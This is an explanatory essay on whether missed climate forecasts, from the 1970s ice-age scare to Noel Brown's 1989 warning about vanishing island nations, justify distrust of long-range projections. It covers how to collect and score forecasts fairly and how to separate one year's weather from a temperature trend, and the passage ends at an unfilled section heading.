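# Missed forecasts of ice ages and climate catastrophe, and how far to trust long-range climate forecasts

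## What climate forecasts are and the argument against trusting them

A climate forecast predicts the average weather of a future period, usually decades away, such as how warm the planet will be around 2050 or how far the sea will have risen by 2100. Governments use these forecasts to set emission targets and decide how high to build sea walls, long before anyone can check the numbers. Scientists have produced them with models since at least 1970, and officials, activists and journalists have added many of their own. Some forecasts with early dates failed, including warnings in the 1970s that an ice age might be coming and later claims that warming would soon drown island nations or clear the Arctic of summer ice. Critics argue from these misses that we shouldn't believe the forecasts for 2050 and 2100 either. Testing that argument requires defining some terms, because much of the dispute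 is about what a given forecast actually predicted.

### Weather, climate and the warming so far

Weather is the state of the atmosphere at one place and time, such as rain in Lisbon on a Tuesday afternoon. Climate is the statistics of weather over a long period, by convention about 30 years. Lisbon's average July afternoon high of about 28 °C is part of its climate, and one chilly July barely changes that average.

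Climatologists usually report a temperature as an anomaly, meaning its difference from the average of a stated reference period. According to *2025 was the third-warmest year on record, Copernicus data show*, a summary from ECMWF, the European centre that runs the EU's climate monitoring service, Europe averaged 10.41 °C in 2025, which was 1.17 °C above its 1991–2020 average. The globe averaged 14.97 °C, which was 1.47 °C above the pre-industrial level, the 1850–1900 average usually used as the baseline for global warming. Europe is warming faster than the world, but its anomaly is smaller here because it is measured from a more recent reference period.

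*Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard figures for warming to date. It is an annual update that follows the methods of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body whose reports have assessed the research since 1990. The decade 2016–2025 was 1.26 °C warmer than the pre-industrial level (range 1.13 to 1.36 °C). Warming caused by people reached 1.37 °C in 2025, and its rate of increase over 2016–2025 was 0.27 °C per decade (range 0.2 to 0.4).

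Forster and colleagues estimate that the observed temperature in 2025 was 1.39 °C above pre-industrial levels, compared with ECMWF's 1.47 °C. They average four datasets, while ECMWF uses its own. They also note that the 1850–1900 baseline only approximates pre-industrial temperatures, since a small amount of warming probably took place between 1750 and 1850. These details matter a good deal when judging a forecast that missed by a tenth of a degree, but not much for a forecast of several degrees of warming.

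### What pushes the temperature around

A forcing is a change in the planet's energy balance, measured in watts per square metre. Earth absorbs roughly 240 watts of sunlight per square metre and, in a steady climate, sends the same amount back to space as heat. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air cuts the outgoing flow by about 4 watts. The surface then warms until the two flows match again, which takes a long time because the oceans absorb so much heat. Forster and colleagues estimate that the remaining gap between the flows averaged 1.04 watts per square metre over 2006–2025, up from 0.40 over 1976–1995.

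Aerosols, small airborne particles such as the sulphates from burning coal, mostly cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. By the central estimate of Forster and colleagues, greenhouse gases alone had warmed the planet by more than 1.6 °C by 2025, but net cooling from other human influences, chiefly aerosols, reduced the total to 1.37 °C. A forecaster who predicted carbon dioxide correctly could therefore still get the temperature wrong by misjudging aerosol emissions.

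The climate also varies without any change in forcing, which scientists call internal variability. The best-known example is El Niño, the warm phase of a recurring Pacific pattern, which raises the global temperature for a year or so. The global temperature was 1.51 °C above the pre-industrial level in 2024 and 1.39 °C above it in 2025, although greenhouse gases kept accumulating. ECMWF attributes part of the exceptional warmth of 2023–2025 to an El Niño, which had given way to neutral or slightly cool conditions in the Pacific by 2025.

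### Predictions and projections

A prediction is a statement of what will happen by a given date. ECMWF comes close to one in noting that, at the current rate, long-term warming could reach 1.5 °C by the end of this decade. The arithmetic is easy to follow: from 1.37 °C at 0.27 °C per decade, the remaining 0.13 °C takes about five years. (The same calculation with the rate of warming in 2015 gave a date more than a decade later, so extrapolations can miss in that direction too.)

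A projection is a statement of what will happen if emissions or forcing follow an assumed path, called a scenario. In *Sea Level Emulator Intercomparison Project (SLEIP) Phase 1*, Nauels, Möller and colleagues ran seven simplified sea-level models out to the year 2300. Their central estimate is a rise of 0.93 metres above the 1995–2014 level under a scenario consistent with holding warming to 1.5 °C, and 2.08 metres under a scenario that researchers have used as a proxy for current policies. The world can follow at most one of those paths, so at least one of the estimates will never be tested directly. Even within the current-policies scenario, the range runs from 0.97 to 11 metres, with the Antarctic ice sheet as the largest source of uncertainty.

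The distinction changes what counts as a miss. Some early modellers assumed that the air would hold 450 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2020, but the level was still only 425.6 in 2025. Given that assumption, even a model with perfect physics would have predicted too much warming. A commenter on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate compared this to a doctor who estimates a patient's cancer risk at no cigarettes, one pack a day and two packs a day. The doctor is not wrong if the patient then smokes a pack and a half.

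Critics can fairly reply that this lets forecasters blame any miss on the scenario. Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist who has long pressed climate modellers to check their old forecasts, took a middle position in the same discussion. He thinks nobody can accurately predict energy use, policy or technology, and he does not fault modellers for failing to. But he expects the range of their scenarios to include what actually happens.

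### Why climate can be forecast when weather cannot

Useful forecasts of daily weather run out after about two weeks. It can seem odd, then, that anyone would attempt 2100.

A weather forecast starts from measurements of the current atmosphere and calculates how it will change. Those measurements always contain small errors, and the errors grow, as the meteorologist Edward Lorenz showed in the 1960s. If an error doubles every two days, it is 128 times as large after two weeks, so an error of a tenth of a degree becomes as big as the difference between a warm spell and a cold one. From then on, the forecast is no more accurate than the seasonal average.

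In January, anyone can predict that July in Lisbon will be warmer because the sun will be higher, even though nobody can forecast the weather there on 14 July. The prediction rests on a known change in the energy supply and needs no measurement of today's atmosphere. A climate projection works in much the same way.

The simplest climate model makes the contrast exact. Let $T$ be the warming, $F$ the forcing, $C$ the heat capacity of the ocean's upper layer, and $\lambda$ the extra heat that the planet loses to space for each degree of warming. Then

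$$C\,\frac{dT}{dt} = F - \lambda T$$

and, for a constant forcing and a starting temperature $T_0$,

$$T(t) = T_0\,e^{-t/\tau} + \frac{F}{\lambda}\left(1 - e^{-t/\tau}\right), \qquad \tau = \frac{C}{\lambda}.$$

The starting state appears only in the first term, which shrinks with time. The forcing appears in the second, which grows towards $F/\lambda$. An error in today's temperature therefore fades, whereas in a weather forecast it would grow rapidly. The real ocean has deep layers that respond over centuries, and its present state still matters for the next few years. This makes forecasts of that length difficult, because they are too long for weather methods but short enough for internal variability to outweigh the effect of forcing.

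The equation also shows where a climate projection can go badly wrong. If $F$ is 4 watts per square metre, the eventual warming is 2 °C when $\lambda$ is 2 and 4 °C when $\lambda$ is 1. Forcing governs the long run, but forecasters still have to estimate $\lambda$, which depends on clouds among other things, and predict how much coal people will burn. Climate can be forecast in principle, but judging whether particular forecasters have done it well requires looking at their records.

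### Two meanings of "ice age"

In ordinary speech, an ice age is what geologists call a glacial period, when ice sheets cover much of North America and northern Europe for tens of thousands of years. The last one ended about 11,700 years ago, and at its coldest the planet was about 5 to 7 °C below the pre-industrial level. During the "Little Ice Age", from roughly the fifteenth to the nineteenth century, the Thames froze in some winters and Alpine glaciers advanced, but the global average temperature fell by only a few tenths of a degree.

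A headline about "a new ice age" could refer to a glacial period or a little ice age, and forecasts of the two involve very different timescales. A scientist who predicted a little ice age by 2000 was wrong, but one who wrote in 1972 that the next glacial period lay ahead, without giving a date, has not yet been proved wrong, because glacial periods take thousands of years to set in.

### The argument

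With the terms in place, the case against trusting climate forecasts runs like this:

1. In the 1970s scientists forecast an ice age.
2. No ice age came.
3. Scientists then forecast catastrophe from warming.
4. The catastrophe did not come by the dates they named.
5. Their forecasts for 2050 or 2100 therefore deserve little trust.

Trump (2025), in *Remarks to the United Nations General Assembly in New York City*, made a version of this argument on 23 September 2025. The US president said that "it used to be global cooling", that warnings about warming came next, and that the predictions of the UN and many others "were wrong". Walling and Borenstein (2025) reported the passage for the Associated Press in *Trump called climate change a ‘con job’ at the United Nations*, and Axios' *Greatest con job* (2025) took its headline from his name for climate change. Trump placed the cooling scare in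 the 1920s and 1930s instead of the 1970s. He also complained that people now say "climate change" because the phrase covers any outcome. This is hard to reconcile with his first complaint, because forecasts that fit any outcome could not have been wrong, but it is fair to demand forecasts that someone can check.

The argument is much older than the speech. The Federalist's *Seven big failed environmentalist predictions* (2015) put global cooling at the top of its list and concluded that environmentalists had destroyed their own scientific credibility. Homewood's *A Short History of Climate Alarm!* (2021), a pamphlet from the sceptical Global Warming Policy Forum, opens with the 1970s ice age scare and goes on to Arctic "death spirals" and drowned nations. The *Failed Climate Prediction Timeline* on the sceptics' blog Watts Up With That? starts in 1960 and was still growing in December 2026.

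People judge stock tipsters and surgeons by their records in the same way, and counting missed forecasts requires no training in physics. But the argument rests on several assumptions, and evidence is relevant to each.

The argument first requires that someone actually made the forecasts. In his speech, Trump cited a UN official's 1989 warning that global warming would wipe nations off the map within a decade. *Trump delivers dumbest climate speech of all time*, from HEATED, a climate newsletter with no sympathy for the president, objects that the official, Noel Brown, meant there was a decade left to reverse the growth of emissions, with irreversible damage to follow eventually. Finding the original words can settle disputes like this one.

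The dates the forecasts were made for must also have passed. This excludes forecasts of sea-level rise by 2300 and forecasts of a glacial period that give no date. Someone must then compare the wording of the remaining forecasts with measurements of the quantity each one predicted.

The word "their" in the last step groups the people who warned of cooling, the people who warned of early catastrophe and the people who now run climate models as one forecaster with one record. Critics often widen the group. Defant (2026), in *A Skeptic's Guide to Environmental Alarmism*, begins with the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and moves on through resource shortages to global cooling and sea level. Ehrlich's famine prediction counts against a climate model only if the two share authors, methods or a bias towards alarm. Even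 forecasts that share an author can use different methods. Stephen Schneider co-wrote a well-known 1971 paper that found only a weak warming effect from carbon dioxide, identified its faults in 1975, and later published a recalculation that proved far more accurate.

The last assumption is that past misses carry over to forecasts for 2050 and 2100. Lomborg (2025), in a newspaper column, cites a study that counted almost a hundred predictions of environmental doom and found that the two-thirds that had come due were all false. That record would count heavily against forecasts for 2100 if they are comparable to the predictions in the study. Whether they are depends on how those predictions were selected and why they failed. Defant's own explanation is that alarming projections often underestimate how much technology, law and institutions can change the outcome. That error would carry over to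 scenarios of future emissions, but it would give little reason to doubt estimates of how much warming a given forcing produces.

### The opposite claim

Some climate scientists think the record of past forecasts is a reason to trust climate models. In *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?*, Gavin Schmidt (2019) described how he and three colleagues had evaluated model projections published between 1970 and 2007. Once they corrected for errors in the assumed forcings, 14 of the 17 projections were statistically indistinguishable from what happened. Schmidt wrote that the models "did remarkably well" and that their success should increase confidence in the current ones.

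Pielke answered in the comments that the best-known projections of the 1980s had predicted too much warming, as he had been saying for years. He also repeated an older objection, that the projections of 1988, 1990, 1995, 2001 and 2007 differ from one another and so cannot all have been right.

The two sides are mostly counting different kinds of predictions. The 17 projections that Gavin Schmidt and his colleagues scored all came from published models and concern the global average temperature. Homewood's pamphlet deals largely with snow, Mediterranean summers, droughts, sea ice and vanishing islands.

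## Collecting past forecasts and stating them so they can be checked

People have published thousands of statements about the future climate, so anyone can find a hundred that failed or a dozen that came true. Neither collection shows how often climate forecasts fail. To find that out, someone has to gather forecasts without regard to how they turned out and state each one so that a measurement could contradict it.

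### Setting the rule before looking at outcomes

The collector first writes down what counts as a forecast and where to look for it. One possible rule is to take every statement published between 1970 and 2000 in the IPCC's summaries and two named newspapers that gives a climate quantity and a date no later than 2025. The collector includes every forecast that fits, even the dull ones that nobody remembers. Another collector could reasonably use only published models, as Gavin Schmidt and his colleagues did, or only journal papers, as a later survey of the 1970s literature did, but the results would then apply only to those models or papers.

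A collector needs a rule for which forecasts to include before gathering them, because a list of failures alone doesn't show how often forecasts fail. Suppose forecasters made 1,000 forecasts and 900 came true. A collector who keeps only the failures ends up with 100 entries, all wrong. The list would look the same if forecasters had made only 100 forecasts and all had failed.

Javier (2017), in *Some Failed Climate Predictions*, a guest post on a sceptic's blog, says openly that to be included, "the prediction must have failed". He also includes forecasts that were not yet due if only a drastic and improbable change could make them come true. On that basis, in 2017 he marked as failed a 1990 IPCC estimate that the world would be about 1 °C warmer by 2025. He concludes that mainstream climate science "usually gets things wrong", but that is a claim about the proportion of forecasts that fail,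 and he left out the ones that came true.

People make a similar mistake when they judge forecasters only after a disaster. Someone who predicts a flood every year will look brilliant the year one comes. So an accurate prediction of an extreme event does not necessarily mean that the forecaster or the method is better, according to climatechange.ie's *The Forecaster's Dilemma*.

The safest approach is to collect forecasts before their dates arrive, because nobody can then choose them by whether they came true. Fabius Maximus (2018), a blogger who dislikes climate alarm, proposed listing forecasts due in the next few years.

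### Finding the original words

Next, the collector traces each forecast to its first publication, because hedges and conditions tend to drop out as a forecast passes from a study to an interview, then to a headline, then to a list of past forecasts.

The changes can be small, as with a famous forecast about snow. *The big list of failed climate predictions* (Watts, 2014) attributes to David Viner, a climate researcher at the University of East Anglia, a statement in 2000 that winter snowfall would become very rare "within a few years". Javier puts quotation marks around "a very rare and exciting event" but not around the deadline. That matches the original article in *The Independent*, where the deadline is the reporter's paraphrase. The published forecast still failed, since snow covered almost all of Great Britain in January 2010, but it is less certain that Viner himself set so short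 a deadline.

### Five fields and a mark

The collector then records five things about each forecast:

- The quantity. "Climate chaos" is not a quantity, whereas the average global temperature is.
- The date by which the event should happen. A deadline for governments to act is a different thing and belongs under the condition.
- The condition, such as an emissions scenario or the phrase "unless governments act".
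- The stated probability. The IPCC's "very likely" means a chance of at least 90%. Many other forecasters write only "could".
- Who spoke, and with what authority. An IPCC report has had many reviewers, while an official giving an interview may be speaking from memory.

A miss should count more against a forecast that was given a higher probability. If someone gives each of 20 disasters a 5% chance, about one should happen, so 19 non-events would not discredit the forecasts. Javier's list includes the physicist John Holdren's remark, as Paul Ehrlich reported it in 1987, that famines caused by climate change could possibly kill a billion people before 2020. That did not happen, but Holdren had called it only a possibility. The list also includes a 2008 study by Stanford researchers that gave a 95% chance of crop failures and food shortages in South Asia and southern Africa by 2030. A miss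 would count more against this study because it gave such a high probability, but 2030 has not arrived yet.

The collector looks up the outcome only at this point, and marks the forecast as a hit, a miss, not yet due, condition not met, or too vague to score. The failure rate is the number of misses divided by the total number of hits and misses. The other three marks should be counted separately, because a forecaster deserves criticism if most of their forecasts are too vague to score.

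Here are five entries from Watts's list, as he quotes them:

| Speaker and year | Quantity | Date | Condition | Stated probability | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Müller, German environment official, 2007 | Global temperature rises by 0.2 °C | Every year | None | None | Miss |
| David Viner, climate researcher, 2000 | Winter snowfall becomes very rare | "Within a few years" | None | None | Miss |
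| *Scinexx*, German science magazine, 2002 | Hotter, drier summers and warmer, wetter winters | 2030 | Carbon dioxide doubles | "Could" | Condition not met |
| *Focus*, German news magazine, 2006 | Large areas of the Alps almost free of snow | 2085 | None | None | Not yet due |
| Bavarian agriculture ministry, 2007 | "Wet and mild" winters | None | None | None | Too vague to score |

Müller's forecast would have made the world nearly 4 °C warmer by now than it was in 2007. He probably meant 0.2 °C per decade, the figure the IPCC published the following month, but the forecast still counts as a miss because he is on record with the wrong number. The *Scinexx* entry is marked as a miss a little early, because doubling the pre-industrial level of carbon dioxide means reaching about 560 parts per million, which is too far above today's level to happen by 2030.

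### What the published lists contain

Watts's list of failures has 107 entries, which a reader of his site sent in. Some are not forecasts. In one, the environmental campaigner Keith Allott praises a British government study as "scientifically robust". In another, the Oxford climate modeller Myles Allen warns about the limits of models, advising against irreversible investments that depend on climate detail at scales of 25 kilometres or less.

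HotWhopper (2014), a blog that exists largely to attack Watts's site, objected that most of the entries either concerned dates from 2030 to 2100 or described things already happening. The blog's author, Sou (2017), made the same complaint about a later list on Watts's site. Although the critic is hostile, the earlier list does include entries for 2050, 2080 and 2085. One of Watts's own readers also complained that most of the quotations gave no context about the period they covered.

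The site's current timeline also includes forecasts that aren't about climate. On 12 November 2026, Watts Up With That? added to its *Throwback Thursday Predictions Archives* a "doomsday" due the next day, from a 1960 paper in *Science* about population growth. A rule that admits only climate forecasts would exclude it.

The best-known collection is *Wrong Again*, published in 2019 by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. It consists mostly of newspaper headlines, many of which the blogger Tony Heller had found. The institute declared that none of the apocalyptic predictions due by then had come true, and The Washington Times (2019) repeated the claim. The claim may well be right about the predictions on the list, but a compiler looking for failures was unlikely to include successes. The list also includes a "new ice age by 2070", which was not due for another 51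 years, and headlines such as "Another Ice Age?" that give no date. A warning that the world had "50 days" to prevent catastrophe sets a deadline for action, so the absence of a catastrophe when the 50 days ended could not refute it.

Some entries do hold up. The institute cites a September 1988 Agence France-Presse report that the sea could cover the Maldives within 30 years, a forecast the report attributed to the country's authorities. The forecast gave a clear quantity and a clear date, and it missed, since the islands were still above water when the period ended in 2018.

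Accounts from the other side can be just as selective. UGA Extension, the University of Georgia's public information service, asks how early climate predictions turned out but presents only ones that came true. Its main example is a 1967 model by Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald that gave 2.36 °C of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide. The service compares this with temperatures through 2016 and calls it a "remarkably accurate 50-year prediction". The model was impressive, particularly as the planet was cooling slightly at the time. But the 2.36 °C came with no date, and carbon dioxide still has not doubled. The 50-year curve combines the model with emissions that nobody knew in 1967. If the *Focus* entry cannot be scored until 2085, then by the same rule Manabe and Wetherald should not be credited with a correct dated forecast.

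*Comparing Global Temperature Predictions*, from Skeptical Science, a site that rebuts climate sceptics, does better in one respect because it tests sceptics' forecasts beside mainstream ones. One sceptic, John McLean, predicted that 2011 would be as cool as 1956 and was badly wrong. But the comparison also includes a forecast for the MIT meteorologist Richard Lindzen that the site reconstructed from his 1989 remarks, while acknowledging that he never made the prediction himself. A rule that requires an original publication would exclude that forecast.

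### A study of apocalyptic forecasts

In *Apocalypse now?* (2021), Rode and Fischbeck collected 79 predictions of catastrophe from climate change, made by public figures since the first Earth Day in 1970. They used online sources and internet searches, then analysed the original texts, as they describe in the notes to their dataset, *List of Climate-Related Apocalyptic Predictions* (2019). By the end of 2020, 48 of the predictions had passed their dates, and all 48 were wrong, according to *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), a summary from their university, Carnegie Mellon. Lomborg's figure of almost a hundred predictions, two-thirds of them past their dates, may come from this study, though the numbers match only roughly.

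None of the 48 forecasts came true, but the choice of subject nearly guaranteed that. Rode and Fischbeck write that people observe apocalyptic forecasts "only in their failure". If one had come true, there might be nobody left to compile a dataset. The 48 are also not independent, because Paul Ehrlich and the then Prince Charles both made such predictions repeatedly, and the prince set a new date when an old one expired. The result shows that people who name a year for climate catastrophe have been unreliable, but it provides very little evidence about forecasts of the global average temperature.

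The time horizons are more informative. The 11 predictions from before 2000 put the catastrophe an average of 22 years ahead, and the 68 later ones put it an average of 21 years ahead. If forecasters had been tracking a real event as it approached, the later forecasts should have given it less time. The comparison is rough, since different people were predicting different catastrophes, and 11 is a small number. Still, the average deadline stayed about two decades away for half a century, which suggests that forecasters were speaking from habit more than calculating.

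Rode and Fischbeck found that 43% of the forecasts they collected did not mention uncertainty. Scientists mentioned it in 81% of their forecasts, while others did so in less than half of theirs. They also found that forecasts without stated uncertainty got more search results. Anyone who collects forecasts by searching the web will therefore tend to find the overconfident ones first, and this may have affected Rode and Fischbeck's own sample.

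They think many forecasts fail in going from a physical change to its consequences. The sea can rise as predicted without causing an apocalyptic flood, because people build defences or move. If a collector records "sea level" and "nations destroyed" separately, the first can be scored without waiting for the second.

### Noel Brown and the year 2000

The warning that Trump cited at the United Nations is a good test of the procedure. It comes from Associated Press' *U.N. Predicts Disaster if Global Warming Not Checked* (1989), a 29 June story based on an interview with Noel Brown, who ran the New York office of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). The story opens with his view that rising seas could wipe out entire nations "if the global warming trend is not reversed by the year 2000".

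The quantity to check is the loss of whole countries to the sea. Brown said a rise of "up to three feet" (about 0.9 metres) was enough to cover the Maldives and other flat island nations.

He gave no date for the flooding. The year 2000 was part of the condition, as the deadline for action. According to the story, governments had a ten-year window before the greenhouse effect went beyond human control, which confirms this reading. The Competitive Enterprise Institute turned the deadline into the date of the disaster with "Rising seas to 'obliterate' nations by 2000", and Trump made the same mistake. Other sceptics, including Homewood and Javier, kept the condition. The mistaken reading is also implausible because the sea would have had to climb about 8 centimetres a year to rise three feet by 2000, more than 25 times the rate that Javier gives for the years after 1993. UNEP's *Potential impacts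 of expected climate change on coastal and near shore environment* uses a much smaller planning assumption of 20 centimetres by 2025.

The forecast depended on the warming trend continuing past 2000. The trend did continue, so defenders cannot excuse the forecast by saying that the world took Brown's advice. Brown's exact wording is uncertain, because the sentence about reversing the trend is the reporter's summary. In the direct quotation, Brown says only that the next ten years offered "an opportunity to start the stabilizing process", a much weaker demand.

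The only statement of probability is the word "could".

Brown was a senior official but not a climate scientist, as Snopes' *Did UN Official Say Nations Would Vanish If Global Warming Not Reversed* (2019) notes. Stjepan Keckes, UNEP's director of ocean and coastal affairs, made a similar claim that summer, telling the Los Angeles Times that "we are talking about loss of nations" (*Global Warming Likely to Produce New Boat People*). He gave no date in that remark either.

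The forecast as published is too vague to score. If we assume a deadline of 2100, the year the background studies used, it is not yet due, and a three-foot rise by then is within the range of 0.31 to 1.1 metres that the IPCC gave in 1990 for high emissions. It is not a miss either way. The same story does contain a forecast with a number and a date, which the lists leave out. Brown said the planet would warm by 1 to 7 °F in the next 30 years. It warmed by roughly 1.1 °F (0.6 °C), which is within his range but at the very bottom, and the range was so wide that the forecast deserves little credit.

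Brown still deserves a good deal of criticism. He told a news agency that nations might vanish and named a year, but did not say when the flooding would come, so he could have expected people to misunderstand. Snopes found no UN report behind the ten-year window. Brown also seems to have overstated the threat to the Maldives, since a UN and US government report the following year said that a rise of two metres, more than double his figure, could flood over half of the populated islands. His claim that the problem would pass "beyond human control" looks wrong if he meant it literally, because in projections by Nauels and colleagues, sea level in 2300 still depends heavily on future emissions.

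The critics' best point is that new deadlines for avoiding catastrophe keep replacing old ones. According to Lomborg, Maurice Strong, who became UNEP's first director, said in 1972 that the world had ten years to avoid environmental catastrophe. Brown gave it ten more in 1989, and according to Javier, the NASA scientist James Hansen gave it another ten in 2006. Fabius Maximus compares these warnings to buses, because if you miss one, another soon comes along. But he exempts the IPCC's physical-science forecasts, which he calls careful and solidly grounded.

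Successive deadlines can all be correct if each refers to a different goal, since the last chance to stop at 1.5 °C comes before the last chance to stop at 2 °C, but the speaker has to name the goal. Brown came close to naming one when he said that about 3 °F (1.7 °C) of warming was already unavoidable and that significant sea-level rise would become a concern beyond that. He did not give the baseline for that warming, so even this threshold cannot be checked with confidence.

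## Telling one year's weather from a climate trend

To check a forecast of a specific quantity and date, someone has to choose a measurement to compare with it, and people on both sides of the climate dispute often choose badly. They may cite a snowy week in London or a record-hot month, which are real observations but don't test a forecast of the average temperature around 2050.

### Matching the measurement to the forecast

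A measurement used to test a forecast should cover the same quantity, region and period as the forecast and start from the same baseline. The snow that covered Britain in January 2010 was a fair test of the forecast attributed to David Viner, which was about British snow. The cold winter was nearly worthless as evidence about whether the planet was warming, although some people took it as proof that it wasn't. Great Britain covers about 0.04% of the Earth's surface, so if it were 3 °C colder than usual for three months, the global average for the year would fall by about 0.0003 °C. Globally, 2010 was one of the warmest years on record at the time.

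A cold winter across all of Europe and North America would count for more, but less than people there might think. Winds that carry Arctic air south usually carry warm air north somewhere else, so much of the cold cancels out in the global average. For the same reason, a heatwave in one region is weak evidence of global warming.

### How many years a trend needs

Even the global average jumps around from year to year. A simple way to describe it is as a trend plus noise:

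$$T_t = a + b\,t + e_t$$

Here $T_t$ is the temperature in year $t$, $a$ is a constant, $b$ is the trend, and $e_t$ is the noise, meaning everything that pushes a single year above or below the line, including El Niño. If someone fits a straight line to $n$ years of data, and the noise is independent from one year to the next with a standard deviation of $s$, the standard error of the fitted trend is

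$$\mathrm{SE}(b) = s\,\sqrt{\frac{12}{n(n^2-1)}}$$

The standard error is the typical gap between the fitted trend and the true one. Doubling the number of years in the record divides this error by about 2.8.

A realistic value of $s$ is 0.1 °C. For ten years, $n(n^2-1)$ is 990, and the formula gives a standard error of 0.011 °C per year, or 0.11 °C per decade. The true trend in recent decades has been near 0.2 °C per decade. Fitted trends fall within two standard errors of the true trend about 95% of the time, so a ten-year trend could easily be anything from slight cooling to warming at twice the true rate. With 30 years of data, the range narrows to between 0.16 and 0.24 °C per decade.

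In practice, a warm year tends to follow a warm year, so each new year adds less information than it would if the noise were independent. If the correlation between neighbouring years is $\rho$ and fades steadily as years get further apart, the standard error grows by a factor of $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/(1-\rho)}$, which is about 1.7 when $\rho$ is 0.5.

| Length of record | Standard error, independent noise (°C per decade) | Standard error, correlation of 0.5 (°C per decade) |
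|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| 17 years | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 30 years | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The factor of √3 is accurate for long records but somewhat too large for short ones. For a ten-year record, it is closer to 1.4, which gives an error in the trend of about 0.15 °C per decade. Even with this smaller error, a planet warming steadily at 0.2 °C per decade would appear to cool in about one decade out of ten.

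The larger a forecast's error, the fewer years of data it takes to detect. Michael Müller's forecast of 0.2 °C of warming per year, or 2 °C per decade, is ten times the real trend, and five years of data are enough to reject it. Telling a trend of 0.2 °C per decade from one of 0.25 °C takes more than 25 years.

Santer, Mears and colleagues (2011), in *Separating signal and noise in atmospheric temperature changes*, did a similar calculation with real measurements. They fitted trends to every period of 10 to 32 years in the 1979–2010 satellite temperature records of the lower troposphere, the lowest few kilometres of the atmosphere. To estimate the noise, they fitted trends of the same lengths to runs of 22 climate models with no change in forcing. The average observed trend was about as large as the noise over 10 years and more than 3.9 times as large over 32 years. For periods longer than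 17 years, it consistently exceeded 95% of the trends that the models produced by chance. They concluded that identifying a human influence on these temperatures takes at least 17 years of data.

In one satellite record, the ten-year trends ranged from −0.05 to 0.44 °C per decade, while all of the 20-year trends fell between 0.15 and 0.25. In model runs with rising greenhouse gases, roughly 10% of the ten-year trends were below zero, which matches the simple formula.

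The estimate of noise came from models, and models that vary too little would exaggerate the significance of any warming. Santer and colleagues checked this as far as the short record allowed, and found that the models varied 10 to 20% more than the real atmosphere on timescales of 5 to 20 years. Even if the true variability over 32 years were 50% larger than in the models, the warming would still be more than 2.6 times the noise. But they also found that the models with rising greenhouse gases warmed 35 to 55% faster on average than the real atmosphere, depending on the satellite record. They suspected that many of the models left out cooling influences such as volcanic dust. The satellite records therefore gave strong evidence of a human influence, but weaker support for the rate of warming in those models.

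### The slow warming of 1998–2012

The best-known argument from a short record is that global warming stopped in 1998. The IPCC's 2013 report put the surface trend for 1998–2012 at only 0.05 °C per decade, about 0.15 below the usual rate. If random variations in the 15 years were independent of each other, the trend's standard error would be 0.06, and the shortfall would look significant at 2.5 standard errors. If variations in successive years have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error rises to about 0.10 and the shortfall is only 1.5 standard errors, which chance could easily produce.

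Starting in 1998 made the slowdown look larger. That year was exceptionally warm because of a very strong El Niño, and several La Niñas, the cool phase of the same Pacific pattern, came near the end of the period. A line that starts on a peak and ends in a dip will be flatter than the underlying trend. Anyone who picks the starting year after looking at the graph also has many chances to find a flat stretch, and the standard error doesn't account for that.

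Some statistical methods do allow for it. Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024), in *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, reviewed earlier studies that had used them and found no change in the trend around 1998. They wrote that the evidence for a pause "lacked a sound statistical basis". The critics were right that the surface warmed slowly in those years, but wrong to infer that the long-term trend had ended. Researchers traced the slow warming partly to the Pacific and partly to changes in forcing.

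### November 2026, the first month above 2 °C

The opposite temptation came on 2 December 2026, when Copernicus data showed that November had been about 2.05 °C above the pre-industrial level. It was the first month above 2 °C in data going back to 1940. Zeke Hausfather, a climate scientist at Berkeley Earth, a group that compiles temperature data, reports in *The first month above 2C* (2026) that November beat the previous record, from December 2023, by 0.27 °C.

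Even this number is easy to misread. *全球单月平均气温或首次较工业化前高出2摄氏度* (张 and 朱, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, gave the month's actual average as 14.53 °C, which is lower than the 14.97 °C average for all of 2025. November is always cooler globally than the year's average, because most land is in the northern hemisphere and land cools quickly in autumn, so the useful comparison is with other Novembers.

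The Danish newspaper report *November slog global varmerekord* (B.T., 2026) put October at 1.75 °C above the pre-industrial level. The anomaly therefore rose by 0.30 °C from October to November, about as much as the long-term trend adds in a decade. Greenhouse gases can't warm the planet that quickly, so most of the jump must have been noise.

El Niño caused much of November's departure from the long-term trend. In NPR's *'Crazy' November record heat hit levels not expected until the 2030s* (2026), Samantha Burgess of Copernicus said that an El Niño usually adds about 0.2 °C to global temperatures and that this one might add twice as much. She also said parts of the Arctic were 12 to 16 °C warmer than normal. Hausfather puts November 0.59 °C above the trend, compared with 0.45 °C for February 2016, the peak of an earlier strong El Niño. Between those two months, the trend rose from about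 1.14 to 1.48 °C. So roughly 0.34 °C of the difference between the two peaks came from long-term warming, and 0.14 °C came from a larger departure from the trend.

This method counts El Niño as noise, which might not be entirely right. The new El Niño began unusually early and only three years after the last one (rasmus 2026, *This new El Niño is different*, RealClimate). Climate models don't agree on whether warming makes El Niños stronger. If it does, part of the November spike is due to human influence.

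The month does show that the trend is now high enough for a very strong El Niño to push the planet past 2 °C for a few weeks. It doesn't show that long-term warming has reached 2 °C, and it is weak evidence of how fast the trend is rising. One month also can't support the conclusion of Johan Rockström, who directs the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and told reporters that November pointed to a planet "showing its first signs of instability". Whether November passed 2 °C is uncertain too, since the figure is preliminary and no other group had published a November estimate by the time Hausfather wrote. He notes that datasets have recently differed by as much as 0.1 °C, so some may put November below 2 °C.

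Many models did not produce a month above 2 °C until the 2030s. The climate scientist Andrew Dessler checked 45 models from about seven years ago, NPR reported, and the midpoint of their dates for the first such month was 2034. El Niños in the models come at random times and vary in strength, so each model first crosses 2 °C when a big enough El Niño coincides with a high enough trend. Earlier strong El Niños peaked at 0.35 to 0.45 °C above the trend. A peak of 0.35 °C would reach 2 °C only with the trend at 1.65 °C, which would happen in about 2032 at Hausfather's recent warming rates of 0.28 to 0.34 °C per decade. The actual spike was much larger, so it reached 2 °C sooner. As a prediction, 2034 was eight years too late, but an early spike is poor evidence about the models' long-term trends.

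### Why the Paris limits are averages

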